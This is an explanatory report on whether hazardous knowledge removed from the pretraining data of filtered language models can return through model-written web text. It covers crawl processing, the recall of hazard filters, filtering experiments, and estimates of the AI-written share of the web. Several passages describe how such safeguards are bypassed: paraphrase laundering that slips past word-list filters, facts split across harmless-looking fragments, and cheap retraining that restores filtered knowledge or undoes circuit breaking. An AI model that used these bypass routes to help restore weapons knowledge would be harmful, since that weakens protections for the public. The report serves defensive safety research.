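# Model-written web text as a route for hazardous knowledge into filtered language models

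## How could knowledge removed from training data come back through the web?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this mainly in pretraining, a long first stage in which a developer runs the model on trillions of words, mostly from web pages, and repeatedly adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions. The model learns facts as well as grammar from this text, so one that has processed many pages about volcanoes or nerve agents can answer questions about them.

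Some developers remove text containing hazardous knowledge before pretraining starts. Hazardous knowledge is information that would materially help someone cause mass harm, chiefly with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. The removal step is called a hazard filter, and a model trained on the remaining text is called a filtered model. Filtering appeals especially to developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that filtered models withstood far more retraining on hazardous text than models with safeguards added afterwards.

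New training sets, however, come from a web where language models write a growing share of the text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24 percent of crawled pages with enough text to analyse contained passages that a model had generated or edited. Many of those models were trained without a hazard filter. If their text contains hazardous knowledge that another developer removed from its training data, that developer's next model may learn it from the web. This is called reabsorption.

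A hazard filter judges what a document contains, regardless of who wrote it, so it treats identical instructions from a chatbot and a chemist the same way. The quantity of model-written text on the web is therefore a poor measure of the risk to a filtered model. Such text can add to the risk in four ways. It may pass the filter more easily than human text on the same subject because the wording differs. It may add copies of hazardous material, so that more of them get past a filter that misses a fixed share. It may spread a dangerous fact across fragments that are each too mild for the filter to remove. Or it may state something that no human had put on the web.

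### From crawl to training corpus

A crawl is a dated snapshot of public web pages collected by a program. The largest open series comes from Common Crawl, a small nonprofit whose archive goes back to 2008 and already exceeded 9.5 petabytes when *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) described it. Common Crawl's main engineer called the share of the web that it covers "very, very small", but the archive is the main source of the open text collections, or corpora, that developers use to train models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97 percent of the documents available for the Dolma 3 corpus and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb.

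Most of a raw crawl never reaches a model. Developers first strip away page code and menus to get plain text, and then delete in several passes. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the counts for 104 crawls that end in December 2024:

| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Extraction of plain text | 252.6 billion |
| Rules against spam, adult sites, very short or long pages, repetition and languages other than English | 38.8 billion |
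| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of long passages that recur across pages | 9.7 billion |

When removing near-copies, the Olmo developers kept the page with the latest crawl date from each cluster, so a recent imitation can displace the original. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes similar steps for 96 crawls, which yielded 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). FineWeb's developers looked for near-copies only within each crawl, so a page that stays online for years can enter the dataset several times.

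The remaining pages are clean but vary in quality, so most developers then apply a quality filter. The filter keeps the documents that a classifier scores as most useful for training, whatever their subject. A classifier is a program that learns to sort texts from labelled examples. The DCLM-Baseline corpus consists of the top 10 percent of cleaned web pages by such a score, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, uses a classifier for educational value, which its makers built from ratings by a Llama model, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). The Olmo developers also repeated the highest-scoring pages. In their example, they drop the bottom 40 percent of pages and include the top 5 percent seven times.

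Hazard filters screen documents for danger rather than usefulness. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version, from the AI company Anthropic. A classifier scores every document for harmfulness, and the developer drops those above a threshold and trains the model from scratch on the rest. O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage version that needs less computation. It first searches each document for words on a list of suspect biological terms, and only documents with two or more of them go on to a classifier that evaluates their meaning. The others, over 90 percent of all documents, enter the corpus directly.

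Quality filters and hazard filters test for different things. A clear page on a dangerous microbe may score well for quality for the same reasons as a clear page on photosynthesis, while a quality filter may remove a garbled page about explosives without screening for explosives. Not every developer uses both kinds of filter. *Olmo 3* lists no screening for weapons among its steps for processing web text.

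Authorship can still matter indirectly, through style. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for comparing their classifiers, so they had models write some. The classifier that ranked first on those documents did not help on real training text. When they added it as a second filtering stage, the resulting model scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge than one trained with no filtering. They suspect that the model-written test documents differed too much from real ones. A filter can evidently work well on one kind of prose and badly on another, though here the model-written text was easier to classify.

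O'Brien and colleagues tested their filter on the DCLM corpus, so their experiments provide little evidence about reabsorption from the kind of web data developers now use. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) notes that DCLM's underlying pool of pages predates 2023 and probably contains only a small amount of AI-generated text.

### Five links between one model and the next

A harmless fact can stand in for a dangerous one. A copper glaze that comes out of an ordinary kiln green will turn red if the potter starves the kiln of oxygen. Suppose that a developer wants a model that does not know this, and sets its hazard filter to remove pages about copper-red glazes. The fact comes back if five things happen in turn:

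1. Another developer's model, trained without the filter, knows the fact from potters' forums and handbooks.
2. That model writes it down, say in a post on kiln mishaps for a ceramics shop.
3. The shop publishes the post where crawlers can reach it.
4. The post passes the filters of the developer who wants the fact gone.
5. That developer's next model sees the fact often enough to learn it.

Each step succeeds only some of the time, and the probabilities multiply. Graf and colleagues use this approach to estimate how often text on a web page ends up in a corpus. In their simulation of reader comments, 71.9 percent of the inserted comments survived plain-text extraction, and 7.2 percent of pages with ordinary comments then passed the remaining filters. Multiplying these rates leaves about one in twenty comments before any hazard filter is applied.

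A model can easily learn about pottery and write about it. This is harder with weapons, since most chatbots refuse open requests for instructions, and what they do write will more often be background than instructions. But a model may also contain information that isn't on the open web, because developers train on books and journal articles as well as web pages, and because a model can combine two facts that no page had joined. If the red glaze had appeared only in an out-of-print manual, the shop's post would put it online for the first time. A developer that uses only web text would then encounter a fact it had never had to remove.

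Publication is another limit, because most of what chatbots write stays in private conversations. But some of it is published in bulk, as in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written entirely by xAI's model Grok. Tom's Hardware reported that ChatGPT had begun to cite it. ChatGPT found those articles by searching the web while it answered, which is different from training on them, but pages open to search tools are often open to crawlers too.

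A page captured by a web crawl may still not reach a training corpus. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracked pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in a maze of machine-generated nonsense. Two crawls from 2025 had captured 36 of these pages, but only one appeared in FineWeb, whose language check had rated it as English with a confidence of 0.985. One page is weak evidence, but since it came from a simple word-shuffling program, a fluent post by a language model should be more likely to be included.

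Whether the glaze post also gets past the hazard filter depends on its wording. If it uses the potters' terms "copper red" and "reduction firing", a word list will catch it and a classifier will probably remove it. But suppose the shop asked for something a beginner could follow, and the model wrote that green pots come out crimson when you shut off the air. That post may contain no listed term, in which case a two-stage filter would let it straight into the corpus. This is paraphrase laundering, in which a model's rewrite keeps a document's content but removes the wording that a filter recognises, whether or not anyone intends it. People paraphrase too, but models do it on request, in any style, at almost no cost.

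Fragments are harder to stop, because no single page contains the fact. One page lists copper among the metals that colour a glaze, another explains that a closed damper uses up the oxygen in a kiln, and a third notes that metal oxides change colour when they lose oxygen. Together they imply that closing the damper changes the colour of a copper glaze. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model can combine such pieces. GPT-3.5 was trained further on only the distances and directions between known cities and places with code names such as "City 50337". It could then often say that City 50337 was Paris, and what people eat there, though nothing in this further training said so. However, the model had about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, all in a narrow format, while fragments on the web would be sparser and buried in other text. The ability was also unreliable, but GPT-4 did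 better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the two were compared, and today's models are much stronger than either. Human-written pages contain fragments too, so model-written text adds to the problem only to the extent that it supplies more fragments or more revealing ones.

At the last link, extra copies increase the number of pages that get past the filter. A filter with 95 percent recall catches 95 of every 100 pages it should. If people have written 200 pages about the red glaze, 10 get through. If models then add 2,000 rewrites that are no better disguised, 110 get through, even though the filter's recall hasn't changed. Removing duplicates helps only partly, because a thorough rewrite shares too little wording with its source to count as a near-copy.

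An extra hundred pages could well be enough to matter. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) trained small models on invented facts, each repeated a controlled number of times. Accuracy rose fastest over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off near 1,000. Other results suggest that the number needed can be lower or higher. In *LMEnt* (2025), a model with one billion parameters learned some facts that its training data mentioned only one to ten times, although it recalled frequent facts better. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) studied models that continue pretraining on new documents. It found that they learned little or nothing about rarely mentioned entities, and that no model ever learned some of them.

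It is well established that models can learn facts from machine-written paraphrases. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) used GPT-4.1 nano to paraphrase texts about invented knowledge 10,000 times each, then added a controlled number of the paraphrases to the pretraining data of a one-billion-parameter model, which learned the material. The added text came to 26 million tokens, only 0.012 percent of the training data but equivalent to tens of thousands of web pages.

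The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has travelled at least part of this route. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two articles from the 1950s, where a scanning program had run two columns of text together. It resurfaced in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. When Snoswell and colleagues gave language models snippets of the original articles, GPT-3 consistently completed them with the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. They identified Common Crawl as the most likely source. The error persists in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and by April 2025 the phrase had appeared in 22 papers. The case shows that an error can pass from the web into successive models, but not whether the later models got it from text that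 earlier models wrote or from the same old pages. No developer had tried to filter the phrase out.

The person who prompts the model, the site that publishes the text and the developer who later crawls it each act for their own reasons, and none of them plans the route that these five links form. A developer may also train on another model's outputs deliberately. *Recycling the Web* (2025), for example, mixed model-rewritten pages one to one with ordinary web text. A developer who does this knows where the text came from and can screen it.

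It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a model was trained on another model's text deliberately or by accident. In December 2023 Grok refused a user's request, citing OpenAI's use case policy, and The Hindu reported that other users wondered whether xAI had trained it on OpenAI's codebase. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, responded to what the Daily Dot described as growing complaints about the issue. He said that the web was "full of ChatGPT outputs" and that the company had picked some up by accident. Grok's refusal was equally consistent with his explanation and the users' suspicions.

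## What does hazard filtering remove, and what does it let through?

The 95 percent recall in the pottery example was hypothetical. A real filter's recall is hard to measure, because someone would have to check the documents it let through, and a training corpus contains hundreds of millions of documents. Developers instead run the filter on a small set of labeled documents, or they train one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text and test both for hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used both methods.

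### From word list to classifier

O'Brien and colleagues filtered out a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge, which let them publish their methods in some detail. They call it proxy knowledge, meaning biology and laboratory techniques that are relevant to biological weapons but not dangerous in themselves. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of this knowledge. The test comes with 24,453 papers that contain proxy knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology.

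To build the word list, they had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extract technical terms from 15,231 of the proxy papers. They then dropped terms that the model classed as irrelevant to biological risk or that were too common in the general papers, which left 6,178 terms. Some are specific, such as "filoviruses", while others, such as "bioinformatics", appear in many kinds of harmless writing.

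In the main corpus of 410 million web documents, 8.42 percent (about 35 million) contained the two or more terms needed to flag a document. A developer can remove all the flagged documents or pass them on to a classifier. O'Brien and colleagues built theirs from ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text. It scores long documents in chunks, from 0 to 1, and a single chunk above the threshold gets the whole document removed. They set the threshold at 0.0105, so even a faint resemblance to the proxy papers could get a document removed. Together, the two stages removed about 5 percent of the documents in the mixture of web pages, papers and reference works that the researchers saved for the end of pretraining. With a threshold of 0.5, they removed 2 percent.

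The classifier was trained on 198,184 labelled documents, 67,517 of which contained proxy knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had a Llama model rewrite each proxy paper as a lecture, an exam and an article, because a classifier trained only on journal papers might miss the same facts elsewhere. These rewrites make up about two thirds of the proxy examples, so the training data included plenty of machine-written prose. However, the instructions for the lectures and articles required Llama to keep all technical terminology, much of which a chatbot would drop when explaining the same facts to a beginner.

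### Mistakes on ordinary text

O'Brien and colleagues tested the word list on labelled documents they had set aside, and it caught 98 percent of those with proxy knowledge. About three quarters of these documents were Llama's rewrites of journal papers, and the rest were the papers themselves. Recall rose to 98.2 percent when the researchers added web pages to the test, but they had taken those pages from the ones the word list had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. The word list's recall on ordinary web pages is therefore unknown. The two-stage filter can't have a higher recall than the word list, because the classifier only receives what the list flags. O'Brien and colleagues report no recall for the classifier itself.

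They think few proxy documents got through because the filter scored high on the labelled set and the filtered models did poorly on the WMDP-Bio questions. The second result is better evidence because it reflects the whole corpus. However, models of that size would also do poorly if the filter had missed some proxy documents but too few for them to learn from.

False positives were common. The word list's precision, the share of flagged documents that contained proxy knowledge, was 58 percent before the researchers added the web pages. Together with the recall, this implies that the list flagged slightly more than half of the harmless documents, though many of those were biology papers, which are unusually hard to tell apart from documents containing proxy knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure error rates on the training corpus, but they examined samples of what the two-stage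 filter had removed. These included a news item about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia article on a basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying.

Such mistakes do little harm, since the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. In a blog post about the work, O'Brien and colleagues concluded that developers should worry more about removing too little than too much. A developer who is worried about reabsorption and suspects that new kinds of text are getting past the filter can therefore probably make it stricter without much harm to the model's general performance.

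Researchers have better measurements on web pages for other kinds of harmful content. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for hate, misinformation, sexual content, self-harm and illegal activity, and tested it on pages from three web datasets, including Common Crawl and FineWeb. Its recall was 81 percent overall, but only 44 percent for hate and violence. The labels in this test came from GPT-4o, which had caught only 79 percent of the harmful pages in a smaller set labelled by human experts. Gemini 2 Flash, given the same instructions, caught 55 percent. Recall can therefore look higher against a model's labels than it would against human judgement. Many of the classifier's errors involved pages that reported on something harmful without promoting it. Weapons knowledge is a different problem, because a neutral textbook account can be as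 useful to an attacker as a manual that encourages violence.

A general safety classifier can flag many harmless documents. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) re-examined 975 documents that its classifier had put in the most severe category and found that only 2.7 percent were severe and 61 percent were benign, including source code, spam and chemical safety data sheets. This audit covered only flagged documents, so it gives no estimate of recall. The corpus also repeats high-quality documents two to seven times, and the classifier scores each document once and applies the result to every copy. If it wrongly passes a well-written page about a dangerous subject, all of the copies stay in.

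Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested their classifiers on model-written answers to questions. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote the harmful answers, in response to weapons-related WMDP questions, and the standard version wrote the harmless ones, in response to ordinary chemistry and biology questions. The best classifier reached 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. It needed too much compute to run on a whole corpus, so they used a much smaller one that scored 0.94. Filters can therefore recognise hazardous knowledge in a chatbot's answer to a direct question about weapons. A web page that mentions the same fact in passing is probably harder to catch.

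### What a filtered model no longer knows

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio gets 46 percent right, against 25 percent for random guessing, so they left out 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also made a completion test, which presents a question without the options and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer.

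| Filter on the main corpus | Filter on the final mixture | Multiple choice | Completion | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models scored about as well as chance on the completion test but well above chance on multiple choice. Since the two tests cover much the same facts, some of that margin may come from skill at eliminating unlikely options rather than from knowledge. The unfiltered model was fairly weak. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size with far more training, scored 65 percent on the same multiple-choice questions, so these experiments don't show how much a filtered model would learn if it were trained for as long as Llama was.

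Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison, also with WMDP questions. They trained models in pairs, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text, and drew replacements from a larger pool so that both had the same number of documents. Accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, which they describe as a reduction of 33 percent. The drop is only 2.9 percentage points, or about 9 percent of the original score. But a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right, so only the part of the score above 25 percent reflects knowledge:

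- Unfiltered: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance
- Filtered: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance
- Reduction: (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 0.33, or 33 percent

If each model guessed at random whenever it had not learned the answer, the unfiltered model had learned about 11.6 percent of the answers and the filtered one about 7.7 percent. Subtracting chance accuracy is the right way to measure the effect, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors. Each accuracy has a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points, and if both were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as low as 25 percent or as high as 41 percent.

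By the same calculation, the third row of the table above shows a 50 percent reduction on multiple choice and 84 percent on completion. The two projects used different models, corpora and selections of questions, so these figures don't establish which filter was better. Two thirds of the measured knowledge remained in Anthropic's case, though. Chen and colleagues could have chosen a stricter threshold, but they picked one that caused no significant loss on harmless subjects. Some of the remaining knowledge may have come from documents the filter missed, and some from harmless science that helps answer the same questions.

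### Filtering parts of documents

An article about growing vegetables without soil may include one sentence on foodborne bacteria, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the unwanted tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while preserving biology.

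Rathi and Radford labelled the tokens using another model, Google's Gemma 2. A sparse autoencoder splits that model's internal activity into thousands of components, many of which correspond to recognisable subjects. They selected 600 components related to medicine and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They also marked neighbouring tokens with weaker activity, so that all of a phrase like "insert the catheter" would be marked. Since this was too slow for a whole corpus, they used the labels to train a small classifier. During pretraining, they either left the marked tokens in the text without training the model to predict them or replaced them with a placeholder.

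One measure of filtering's effect is how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical papers as well as a filtered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, it would need about 30 times less than a model trained with document filtering, and more than 7,000 times less than one trained with tokens replaced. This doesn't mean that the filtered model knew 7,000 times less. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

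Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The larger models were trained on more text, and so presumably on more medical text that the filter missed, yet they fell further behind their unfiltered counterparts. This is evidence against the worry that larger models will learn a filtered subject from whatever the filter misses. The filtered models did still improve at medicine as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from a handful of examples.

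Their results suggest that the classifier's accuracy matters. When they flipped some of its labels at random, filtering became much less effective, and the first few errors did the most damage. They could compensate for a poor classifier by filtering more aggressively, but this reduced general performance somewhat, with less effect on larger models. Random errors probably understate the problem, because errors on model-written text might all fall on the same subject, for example if chatbots explain it in words that the classifier doesn't flag as hazardous.

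*DETER* (2026) trains a model against an unwanted subject during pretraining, again with medicine as the example. This method has the same problem as filtering, because it needs a classifier to find the relevant text and the model can still learn from any documents the classifier misses.

Even an accurate classifier may be trained to detect the wrong thing. Rathi and Radford trained theirs to find medical knowledge, but a passage can improve a model's medical ability without containing any. They also note that GPT-2, an older model, learned some basic French from occasional snippets in its English training documents. Token filtering should help with short passages like these, if the classifier detects them.

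### A cleaner test with proteins

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) examines filtering in models that learn from sequences of amino acids, much as a chatbot learns from sequences of words. These models can help predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data using the species recorded for each protein in a public database, so they did not have to judge prose. In the strictest version, they also removed proteins from other organisms that closely resembled viral ones.

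The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and the effect of filtering grew with size, as in Rathi and Radford's experiments. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predictions of viral mutations and laboratory results rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071 for models trained without any viral proteins. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both. At the largest size, most of the damage from filtering was to predictions for retroviruses, the viral family that the unfiltered models had predicted best.

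This filter has an advantage over any web filter because a database entry states which organism a protein comes from. If filtering had failed even with that label, it would be unlikely to work on web pages. Its success is weaker evidence that filtering would work there, since nobody labels web pages by the dangerous facts they contain.

In the same experiment, Maiwald and colleagues further trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63 percent of the original gap. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained behind. A filter can evidently remove every example of a subject and still leave material that helps a model with that subject. The web equivalent would be harmless science that makes a dangerous fact easier to work out.

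### Retraining and search

Filtering would be of limited use if retraining could easily restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by retraining their filtered models on the full set of 24,453 proxy papers twice, for about 300 million tokens and 10,000 steps (each step is one update to the parameters). The models learned some of the material but still did noticeably worse on WMDP-Bio than the original unfiltered model. They also tested circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text. It failed after a small amount of retraining. Even retraining on unrelated Wikipedia articles undid it, but had no effect on the filtered models' proxy knowledge.

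Maiwald and colleagues view the same result less favourably. They estimate that one such retraining run would cost about 50 dollars and treat it as enough to restore the lost performance, although O'Brien and colleagues report that a gap remained. Maiwald and colleagues' own protein models recovered almost completely for less than 80 dollars. Both figures are for an attacker who already has suitable data. Protein sequences are in public databases, but good text on weapons is harder to collect. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than 200,000 dollars to produce.

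The type of filter also affects how much retraining a model needs to catch up. When Rathi and Radford retrained their largest models on medical papers, the model with tokens removed needed 13 times as much text as one whose medical knowledge they had tried to erase after training, and the model with whole documents removed needed 1.5 times as much. They also found that larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training, but Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite with proteins.

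All of these experiments used concentrated text on the removed subject. In a web crawl, the same material would be scattered among billions of unrelated pages, so a model's resistance to retraining is only indirect evidence that it would resist relearning the subject from a crawl.

A filtered model can also use hazardous information that it never learned in training if the information is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each of 1,000 summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered at close to chance without the summaries, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant summary was in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped by interfering with the model's use of the summary, but no defence worked against retraining combined with access to the text. Model-written pages about weapons could therefore help a user of a filtered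 model that can search the web, even if no developer trains on them.

### What changes with a newer crawl

The four filtering experiments differ in how much they can say about a web that models have partly written.

| Experiment | Source of the training data | How the filter identifies its target | Tests on model-written documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Mostly DCLM, whose web pages predate 2023 | Terms from papers; a classifier trained on papers, Llama's rewrites and web pages | Rewrites of papers, mostly with the technical terms kept |
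| Chen and colleagues | Not stated | A classifier trained on labelled harmful and harmless text | Claude's answers to exam-style questions |
| Rathi and Radford | FineWeb-Edu | A classifier trained on papers and web pages that other models had labelled | No separate test |
| Maiwald and colleagues | A protein database from 2021 | Species records and similarity between sequences | Not applicable |

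FineWeb's crawls run into 2024, so Rathi and Radford's corpus probably included some model-written pages. But they report their classifier's performance on FineWeb-Edu as a whole, where a weakness on a small part would hardly show. O'Brien and colleagues' final training mixture contained a small amount of text that was certainly model-written: 20,000 biology questions and answers from a collection called Camel, which its makers generated with GPT-4. O'Brien and colleagues looked at a sample of the Camel documents that their filter had removed, and most contained relevant biology. So the filter can recognise at least some hazardous material in that style, but the sample doesn't show how much the filter missed.

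The word list also goes out of date. Its terms come from a fixed set of papers, so it lacks techniques that researchers named later. Web pages from 2026 may discuss such techniques, whether a person or a model wrote the pages. Developers can update the list, but only for subjects they already know to look for.

The most direct test would be to filter crawls from before and after the spread of chatbots in the same way, train a model on each and compare what they know. None of these four projects did that. An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that the results would need careful interpretation. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the proxy papers with false information and added these versions to the final stage of a filtered model's training, hoping to make the model more resistant to attack. Instead, the model's scores on the proxy questions often rose. The researchers suspect that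 the false papers made the model familiar enough with biological language to guess better. If so, a filtered model trained on a newer crawl could score higher on such a test without having learned any hazardous facts.

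## How much of a new crawl is written by language models?

Published estimates of the model-written share of web text in 2025 and 2026 range from a tenth to a half. The estimates differ mostly because they count different things, such as all the pages in a crawl or only the new ones. Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 24 percent for August 2026 is the most useful for a developer building a training set from a recent crawl.

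The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, the first from January 2019. For each crawl, they chose 20,000 domains and picked pages at random within each. They included all of the most heavily linked domains, about 900 per crawl, because a simple random sample would have contained few pages from them. They later weighted the results to match the whole crawl. They analysed only pages with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), because detectors are unreliable on shorter passages. This rule excluded 42 percent of the captured pages, including login screens and pages that contain little besides menus.

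The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. These rates imply that the share was about 11 percent in January 2025 and more than doubled in the next 19 months.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A synthetic-text detector flags some human-written pages and misses some model-written ones, so the share it flags can be too high or too low. If p is the true share of model-written pages, then:

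flagged share = p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate

Solving for p gives:

p = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector has 75 percent recall and a 5 percent false positive rate, and it flags 190 pages out of 1,000. The formula gives (0.19 − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05) = 0.20, or 200 model-written pages. The detector caught 150 of these and missed 50. It also wrongly flagged 40 of the 800 human-written pages, or 5 percent.

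Visokay and colleagues use the same logic in a larger statistical model, with separate error rates for different kinds of page. Their main detector was Open Pangram, an open-weight program built on a small Llama model. To measure its false positive rate, they ran it on 30 crawls from before 2022, when the web contained very little model-written text, and treated every flag as a mistake. It flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. Mixed pages make up about a quarter of a crawl, so errors on them alone would have made roughly 7 percent of a 2021 crawl look model-written. The mistakes clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered many of them. A stronger commercial detector, Pangram 4, flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period, so Open Pangram's flags were almost certainly errors rather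 than early machine text.

The researchers measured recall on labelled test collections, where they knew which texts a model had written. Open Pangram caught 72.5 percent of the fully generated English texts. This figure excludes one collection that overlapped with the detector's training data. Including it would have raised the apparent recall to 89.9 percent and lowered the estimate of model-written pages by about a fifth. In other languages the detector caught only 36.3 percent, and those test texts covered few languages and came from 2023 models.

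The correction is weakest for recent years. On its own, a rise in flagged pages could mean either that models are writing more of the web or that the detector is making more mistakes on human text. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the error rates changed only once, after 2021. Fifteen versions of their model that share this assumption put the August 2026 figure between 22.3 and 24.2 percent. A version with no change in the error rates gave 27.7 percent but fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot, they let the false positive rate drift from one crawl to the next, and the estimate fell to between 9 and 22 percent, depending on how freely the rate could drift. The pilot data did not favour either assumption. The published margin of error, 22.9 to 24.4 percent, is too narrow because it was calculated as if the single change were certain.

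A second detector, Binoculars, was meant to independently check the English pages. It did well enough on the test collections but little better than chance on real web pages, and it flagged only 8 to 13 percent of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged. The 24 percent estimate therefore depends almost entirely on Open Pangram.

### Where the model-written pages are

Model-written text is unevenly spread across the web. Visokay and colleagues estimate these shares for August 2026:

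| Grouped by | Pages | Share with model-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English only | 32.8% |
| | English and another language | 20.2% |
| | No English | 17.0% |
| Domain type | .com | 29.5% |
| | .net | 20.4% |
| | .org | 14.6% |
| | .edu | 6.1% |
| | .gov | 5.8% |
| Links from other sites | Least-linked tier | 27.5% |
| | Most-linked tier | 11.6% |
| Length | 300 words or more | 30.2% |
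| | 150 to 299 words | 16.7% |
| | Under 150 words | 15.2% |

Since January 2025 the share has risen by 10.8 percentage points a year on English-only pages and by 4.8 points on pages without English. The share for pages without English is the least certain figure in the table, because only one detector scored them and its recall in other languages was poor. Estimates of that share ranged from 13.3 to 18.4 percent across versions of the statistical model, but the share was higher on English-only pages in every version.

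The researchers ranked domains by PageRank, which scores a domain by how many other domains link to it and how important those domains are. The highest tier contains only 0.001 percent of domains, among them Wikimedia, the Internet Archive and the European Union. The lowest tier contains 90 percent, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The two lowest tiers together hold 70.5 percent of the eligible pages and account for 79 percent of the overall increase since December 2021.

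Some of these patterns could explain others. For instance, .gov pages might differ from .com pages in language or length. When Visokay and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the gap between .com and .gov narrowed only from 23.6 to 18.9 percentage points, and the gap between the most-linked and least-linked tiers hardly changed.

Low shares of model-written text on the best-known sites give a developer limited protection, because most pages in a crawl come from obscure sites. Someone who mainly reads university and national newspaper sites will come across much less of this text than a crawler that collects pages from everywhere.

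Page length also matters, since models learn from words rather than pages. Long pages are about twice as likely as short ones to contain model-written text, so the pages that contain it probably hold more than 24 percent of a crawl's words. But people may have written much of the text on those pages, and the study doesn't estimate what share of the words came from a model.

### Why other counts are higher or lower

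Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center essay. They sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 crawls and found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10 percent of the pages from the July 2026 crawl. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35 percent. However, only 10 to 15 percent of pages give a publication date, and these are not a random subset of the web, according to the methodology published with the essay.

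Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) also arrived at about 35 percent in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, but for new sites in mid-2025. They took English pages that the Internet Archive had captured for the first time, no more than one per site in each month's sample, and ran the longest paragraph of each through a commercial detector. Pew's figure covers pages published over more than three years, so the match is partly a coincidence.

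*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classifies whole sites, scoring 15 pages from each and counting a site only if a model appeared to have generated most or all of its prose. Among sites whose earliest sampled page dates from January to July 2026, 20.9 percent qualified. Across all 117,069 sites in the sample, which goes back to 2020, the share was 7.3 percent. He and Govindan treat both figures as lower bounds because their detector misses text from many of the newest models.

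The highest figure is for articles. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, analysed 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl with three commercial detectors and averaged the results. Models had written most of the text in 49.9 percent of the articles published in the first quarter of 2026.

| Source | What it counts | Text it checks | Detector errors | Share |
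|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in the August 2026 crawl, all languages | Main text of 500 characters or more | Corrected | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages in the July 2026 crawl | Full body text, no stated minimum | Not corrected | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated pages in that crawl published since ChatGPT's release | The same | Not corrected | 35% |
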